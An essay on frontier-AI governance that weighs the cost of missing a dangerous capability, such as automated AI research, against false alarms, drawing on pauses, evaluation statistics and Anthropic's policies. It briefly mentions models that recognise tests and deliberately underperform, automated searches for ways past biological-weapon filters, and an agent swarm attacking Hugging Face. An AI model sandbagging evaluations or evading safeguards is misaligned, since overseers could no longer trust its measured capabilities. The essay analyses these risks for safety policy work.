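Nobody knows T, but a few people have guessed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He may be wrong, but if his timing is right, a law that nobody had started drafting by that September would probably arrive too late.

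Preparation shortens R. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started then would have finished in 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic determined that it had met its research threshold in November 2026.

A quick response can also leave time for a slow one. In the example, recognition comes after six months at double pace, with 12 months of normal progress left before the danger. If the company then returns to the old pace, that progress takes 12 months instead of six, and the law that takes a year arrives just in time. This works only if nobody else reaches the danger first.

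### What a slowdown would need

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted society to have "the option to buy time", but did not call for a pause. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, because these tools do not yet exist. Building them early would reduce R before anyone knew whether a slowdown was necessary.

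Anthropic had described in June what those tools would have to do. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification is the hardest part because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many innocent uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

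Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. The evaluators come first because without them nobody could check the limits. His case for slowing down is an option-value argument. He thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, but in 2023 he saw little point in slowing down because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

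The US government responded quickly but lightly. By the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A voluntary accord takes much less time to adopt than a law, but it leaves each company free to decide how much competitive advantage to give up.

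Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could better protect the weights and improve alignment. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

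The new measure most relevant to a missed capability is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time. Amodei suggests a legally required wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen.

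Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurdly short. He calculates that the waits would add up to only 84 days, even if six more generations remain before the point of no return and all progress stops during each wait. By the same arithmetic, the legal proposal would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

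But progress would not stop, because researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose research runs at 1.5 times the normal speed with the old model and twice the normal speed with the new one. During a 14-day wait, the company makes 21 days of normal progress instead of 28. With the new model, it makes up the missing seven days in three and a half, so the wait delays it by three and a half days in total. A 90-day wait for each generation would delay it by about 22 days each time, or four and a half months over six generations. To gain a year, an agency would have to make the wait much longer.

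The wait is more valuable as time for testing. Ninety days would have covered METR's entire autumn review of Anthropic, while 14 days would have covered less than a fifth of it. The rule applies only to models that the company judges to have advanced the frontier, so a company that underestimates a new model could skip the wait as well. A company is less likely to make that error than to misjudge whether a model can automate research, because general progress is easier to measure.

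### Does one company's pause only change who leads?

Anthropic makes the usual objection to acting alone, that a pause by one company would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. How far this is true depends on how long the pause lasts. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for six, the best model in the world doesn't improve for three months, until the nearest rival catches up. After that, the pause changes only who leads. A pause by the leader can therefore delay the frontier by up to the length of its lead, while a pause by any other company hardly delays it at all. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

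Missing the capability might make a later pause easier. A company that unknowingly ran at double speed for six months while its rivals kept to the old pace would gain six months on them, and could then pause for six months to correct the error without losing ground overall. But Amodei says AI has begun to speed up research across the industry, in which case the company may have no extra lead to use.

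Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks the objection is aimed at the weakest kind of pause. He proposes that one company stop its largest training runs on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others do not follow. At worst, the company would then lose a limited amount of ground. He also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do.

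Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued this autumn against pressing AI companies and their staff to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander supports a global pause but wants to keep a fallback in case none comes. Under that fallback, the more careful companies would race ahead, spend their lead on making the strongest model safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to the openly domineering plan to win the race because "we are the good guys".

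The fallback also depends heavily on good measurement. A company following it has to know how capable its own models are and how far its rivals trail it to choose when to stop racing and start using up its lead. If it has missed its models' ability to automate AI research, it will keep accelerating past the point where it should have stopped.

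## How heavily should a miss be weighted against a false alarm?

A developer that weights misses heavily will restrict some models that turn out to be harmless. How heavily it can reasonably weight misses depends on how much harm those mistaken restrictions do and whether it can undo them.

### What a false alarm costs

The most visible harm from a false alarm is delay. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns against slowing AI down lightly, because more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. A company can quickly lift a restriction after three months, but that doesn't give the time back to a patient who needed one of those cures.

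Security spending after a false alarm is easier to accept. The company doesn't get the money back, but it keeps the stronger security, which its next model may need anyway. When models improve every few months, a company that overprotects a harmless model has often done the work early.

The company also loses whatever the restricted model would have added to safety research. Models are already good at some of this work. Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model. A company can avoid part of the loss by restricting only some uses. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, bars a new model from research on making future models more capable but allows other uses.

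Falling behind less careful developers may be the hardest effect of a false alarm to reverse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that responsible developers who stop alone would lose their ability to do safety research. Faster research makes this worse. A company that pauses for three months while a rival moves at twice the old pace falls behind by six months of normal progress, with little benefit if the alarm was false.

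False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Staff who have seen several will reasonably pay less attention to the next alarm, and lifting the restriction does not restore their trust.

Managers may also lose patience with the rule and rewrite it, as Mowshowitz expects when a model seems to have crossed a threshold harmlessly. He wants developers to honour thresholds even then, because that is the purpose of a commitment. He accepts that they must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise they could never risk adopting a strict one, but he thinks they should need much better reasons when a model is about to cross the threshold.

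Anthropic's record partly supports his view. In 2024 it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, after deciding that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for stronger safeguards. In May 2026 it narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons from models that significantly help attackers to models that can substitute for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks its models may already significantly help attackers but do not meet the new threshold.

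Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold. Crossing that threshold mostly commits the company to a programme of work, so it gave up fairly little by admitting it. A threshold that stopped the company's research would give it a much stronger motive to redefine the terms. A severe response to a low threshold could therefore produce fewer honest alarms than a mild response would.

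### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it could not show were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was worried about models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below that level not to need the safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

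Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. It also observed that models take longer to assess as they approach one. So it turned on the safeguards, released the model and kept testing. It had planned this since the launch of Sonnet 3.7, partly to be ready before the need was certain and partly to start finding faults in the safeguards early.

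The precaution had modest downsides. Filters on conversations about biological weapons would sometimes block legitimate requests and used a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to approve some actions. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", and the company reserved the right to turn the safeguards off if it later cleared the model.

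In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The change made the precaution easier to implement just as it came into force.

The provisional safeguards are still in place, and Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them. Starting early seems to have been worthwhile. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that searches for ways past the biological filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, and it took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months.

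But in this same case, Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' conversations for the first eleven months after the safeguards went live. About 50,000 people had access through the affected platforms, and the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging that reviewers relied on. Anthropic raised the alarm early, but doing so on weak evidence does little good if nobody checks that the resulting safeguards work.

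Opus 4 is a favourable case for precaution because customers could use the model while Anthropic kept testing it. The closest equivalent for research automation would be to give researchers the model with full logging and extra review. Withholding the model altogether would be much more restrictive, and the success of the Opus 4 precaution is little evidence of whether that would be justified.

### What a clean result is worth

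Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can automate a dangerous share of AI research. Its test catches 70% of the models that have this ability and clears 90% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability and 800 don't. The test wrongly clears 60 of the 200 and correctly clears 720 of the 800. So 60 of the 780 cleared models, or 7.7%, have the ability.

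By the F/(F + M) rule, a developer that considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm should restrict the model if the probability that it has the capability is above 16.7%. For a developer that considers a miss 20 times as bad, the threshold is 4.8%. At a probability of 7.7%, the first developer can go ahead and the second cannot. This test is useless on its own to the second developer, which would restrict the model whatever the result.

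A developer can work out in advance how strong a clean result has to be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives this from L, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, and O, the prior odds that the model is capable. The result must be at most 1/(L × O) times as likely to come from a capable model as from an incapable one. If the model has a 20% chance of being capable, the odds are 0.25, so the limit is 0.8 for a cost ratio of 5 and 0.2 for a ratio of 20. This test gives a clean result to 30% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones, a ratio of 0.33, which is low enough for the developer with a cost ratio of 5 but not for the one with a cost ratio of 20.

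A second, independent clean result lowers the ratio to 0.11 and the probability to 2.7%, which is below both lines. But two tests are independent only if the second is equally likely to miss a capable model whether or not the first missed it, and tests often share a weakness that could make both miss it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other testers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Repeating the first evaluation with the same poor tools would have made testers more confident in the wrong answer.

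Suppose half of the misses in the example come from a shared weakness like this, so that 15% of capable models go undetected by every test of the same kind. Two clean results then leave a probability of 5.2%, which is above the 4.8% line again. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability would stay at 7.7%. A developer therefore learns more from a second test of a different kind, such as one by an outside team with its own tools. Even that won't help much if the model can recognise tests and deliberately does badly on all of them.

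The 70% is also hard to measure. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model known to have the ability, and says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how many their tests catch. For research automation, a suitable control may not exist until some model has already acquired the ability. A developer could give the test to its own researchers, who can do the job, but a test that works on people may still fail to bring out the same ability in a model.

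### What repeated failure can rule out

To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer can have it attempt a task many times. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi explain how to analyze the results statistically. The tester picks a success rate that would matter, assumes the model succeeds at least that often, and checks whether the results justify rejecting that assumption.

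A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate still plausible at the 95% confidence level. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
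|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column matters for research automation because a company can run a model many times and keep the best result, as long as it can tell which result is best. A model that succeeds one time in 30 could therefore be very useful. But an evaluator needs to see about 89 failures in a row to rule out that success rate, which takes about 20 months of model time on a week-long task.

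Testers can save some of this effort by checking results as they come in and stopping once they have enough evidence. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They also reanalyse published evaluations and conclude that several widely cited findings that a capability is absent rest on too few attempts to support the policy claims made about them.

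Similar attempts provide less information than independent ones. By Kaur's formula, if a test has 25 variants of each question and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 questions provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A single attempt can easily miss a problem. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured how often AI agents do irreversible damage while carrying out tasks. The smallest model did damage on 7 of 20 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on one, but auditing that one task with a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. If the runs are independent, an auditor needs 18 to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

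The 95% convention also ignores how much harm an error does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety studies should treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. It recommends at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. This improves on the 80% chance of detection that many studies in other fields accept, but at the recommended minimum both error rates are still 5%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer may want to accept a false alarm rate far above 5%.

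The paper also warns against strict corrections for running many tests at once, such as the Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence from each test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the same correction as a safeguard. The two positions are compatible because the correction's effect depends on what testers assume by default. Demanding stronger evidence makes misses more likely if they assume that a model is safe until the results show otherwise, but less likely if they assume that it is capable. A developer can therefore give misses more weight by requiring proof that a model is safe, rather than proof that it is capable.

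### Where to put the weight

The most direct method is to make the test harder to pass by lowering the score that triggers an alarm. If the scores of capable and incapable models follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the developer in the example could lower that score until the test missed only 5% of capable models, but the test would then also flag 44% of incapable ones. The table compares this with other rules, counting one false alarm as a loss of 1 and ignoring the cost of the tests.

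| Rule | Capable models missed | Harmless models restricted | Average cost if a miss costs 5 | Average cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, original pass mark | 30% | 10% | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| One test, stricter pass mark | 5% | 44% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Two independent tests, restrict if either gives an alarm | 9% | 19% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| The same two tests, if they share half of their misses | 18% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.86 |
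| Restrict every model | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The stricter pass mark more than halves the average loss when a miss has a weight of 20, but slightly raises it when a miss has a weight of 5. Adding a good second test works better at both weights. But if the second test shares the first one's weakness, a developer who gives a miss a weight of 20 would do better to restrict every model without testing.

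Another method is to leave a safety margin by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, provide a simple model of when this works. They place all abilities on a single scale of danger and give the tests a sensitivity r at each point on it. If r is constant, the chance that testers have noticed a model crossing the alarm level by the time it is a distance d past that level is

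1 − e^(−rd).

With a sensitivity of 1 and a margin of 3, the chance of an alarm before the dangerous level is 95%. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the same margin gives 26%, so a margin helps little if the tests don't work well inside it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* includes a simulation in which sensitivity drops to 0.1 past a certain point, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. Beyond that point, the tests increasingly underestimate the danger. The paper recommends that evaluators divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. The model can't be used to choose the width of the margin, because its tests never give false alarms.

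Anthropic's policy originally included a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to establish how large a buffer should be. A buffer also lasts less time as progress speeds up. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, the baseline Anthropic uses as an illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At twice that pace, it lasts about five. Barnett and Thiergart add that relying on a buffer means assuming a warning sign will appear before the danger does, and that the two could appear together.

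More frequent testing catches a capability sooner. If a capability is equally likely to appear at any time, testing every six months detects it three months late on average, and testing every three months halves the delay. But Anthropic moved from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter interval had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each test flags 10% of harmless models, testing a harmless model every quarter gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and testing it every month gives a 72% chance.

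Continuous internal metrics, like those Chan and colleagues propose, avoid the wait between tests and do not require anyone to draw out the model's best performance, but someone still has to look at them. In a September 2026 letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the first of the company's cybersecurity incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

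A developer can set a different line for each response. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm that any of three responses would prevent, and that an unnecessary response does 1 unit of harm if it is extra logging, 5 if it is restricting the model and 50 if it is a pause. The lines are then about 1%, 4.8% and 33%. After one clean result, at 7.7%, the developer should log and restrict but not pause. In reality logging prevents less harm than a pause does, which raises the line for logging. If logging prevents only a tenth of the harm, its line is about 9%, and it is no longer worthwhile at 7.7%. Anthropic's policy allows for this kind of graded response, in which earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the safeguards.

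### Safeguards worth having either way

Some precautions are worth taking even if the alarm is false. For these, F in the formula is zero or negative, so the developer doesn't need to know the probability.

IFP builds its proposals around this idea. It suggests that near-term measures should target only serious and irreversible harms, and should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never takes off. It also suggests that they avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising the more careful companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone could misuse. The last condition reflects another way a false alarm can be hard to reverse, since governments seldom close an agency when its original purpose proves mistaken.

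The report makes 23 recommendations for the United States. One is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year so that it could place staff inside the leading companies. Others include stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease, more disclosure by companies, and technology for verifying that rivals are keeping an agreement. Most of these would also help against other dangers.

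IFP also wants the government to decide in advance which research activities are too risky and what should happen if a company pursues them. Companies would move staff and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work or to putting existing models to wider use, rather than stop everything. This would make a false alarm less harmful, because the company would still get something useful from those resources.

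People might also find it easier to agree on the threshold beforehand than to agree on the risk. Someone who thinks research can never speed up that much gives up nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

Companies can take similar steps. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published a practice report on the risk from misaligned models, before company policy required one, and had METR review it. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it knew future models would be close to its research threshold, so it committed to writing reports on their capacity for sabotage. If those models had fallen well short of the threshold, Anthropic would have lost some staff time and gained experience.

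IFP's proposals are generally inexpensive, but most would only help a government notice a problem or respond to it. They would not stop a company from using a model whose abilities it had misjudged. Some, such as tighter export controls on chips, would also cost chip sellers money whether or not research automation turns out to be dangerous.

### Shorten the lag or raise the weight?

Giving misses more weight makes them less common but makes false alarms more common. Finding errors sooner reduces the harm from a miss without restricting any more harmless models. In the earlier example, increasing the chance of catching an error in time from 50% to 90% raised the probability at which the company should restrict a model from 7% to 21%. A company that finds its mistakes quickly can therefore reasonably let more models through. Faster discovery also helps with dangers that nobody thought to test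 for, which no pass mark can do.

Better monitoring helps little if a stolen file or a leaked method does its damage at once, because discovering the capability after one month is then little better than discovering it after six. The company would still need time to respond. Good monitoring may also take many months to build, whereas a company can lower its threshold today.

A company may also underestimate its lag, because its records include only the errors it has found. Anthropic knows that it took eleven months to notice the missing filters, but it can't know the lag for a problem that nobody has noticed yet. A company could get a fairer figure by planting errors deliberately. For example, it could quietly give one team a stronger model than the one named on the label, with extra monitoring, and measure how long somebody takes to report that the model is surprisingly good at research.

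Until a company has evidence of this kind, it has reason to keep weighting misses heavily. If the evidence shows that the company catches most errors within weeks, the case for a high weight weakens, except for harms that happen immediately.

### Why the weight needs a limit

The weight given to a miss has to be finite, even if a miss could end human control over AI. Anthropic's August risk report, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says that models with dangerous goals could cause "unbounded harm". But as the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm grows, the probability at which the developer must act falls towards zero, and no test can bring the probability of a capability down to zero. With unlimited weight, the developer would therefore have to treat every model as dangerous, however weak.

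A large but finite cost ratio can cause the same problem. In the example, each independent clean result cuts the odds that the model has the capability to a third of what they were. A developer that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would need six clean results in a row, which a harmless model would achieve only 53% of the time. The problem is worse if 15% of capable models get past every test of the same kind, because no number of clean results can then bring the probability of capability below 3.6%. Any developer with a cost ratio above about 27 would then restrict every model and might as well not test. To avoid this, it would need a different kind of test or cheaper safeguards.

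A very large harm can also appear on both sides of the ratio. If a careful developer pauses because of a false alarm, a careless one may take the lead and cause the same catastrophe. Suppose a miss adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and an unnecessary pause adds a tenth of a point. The worse the catastrophe, the less other harms matter, and the closer the ratio comes to 10. The developer should then pause only if the probability that the capability is present exceeds about 9%, even if the catastrophe would be extremely bad. Extra logging hardly affects who leads, so a developer can justify a much higher ratio for logging than for a pause.
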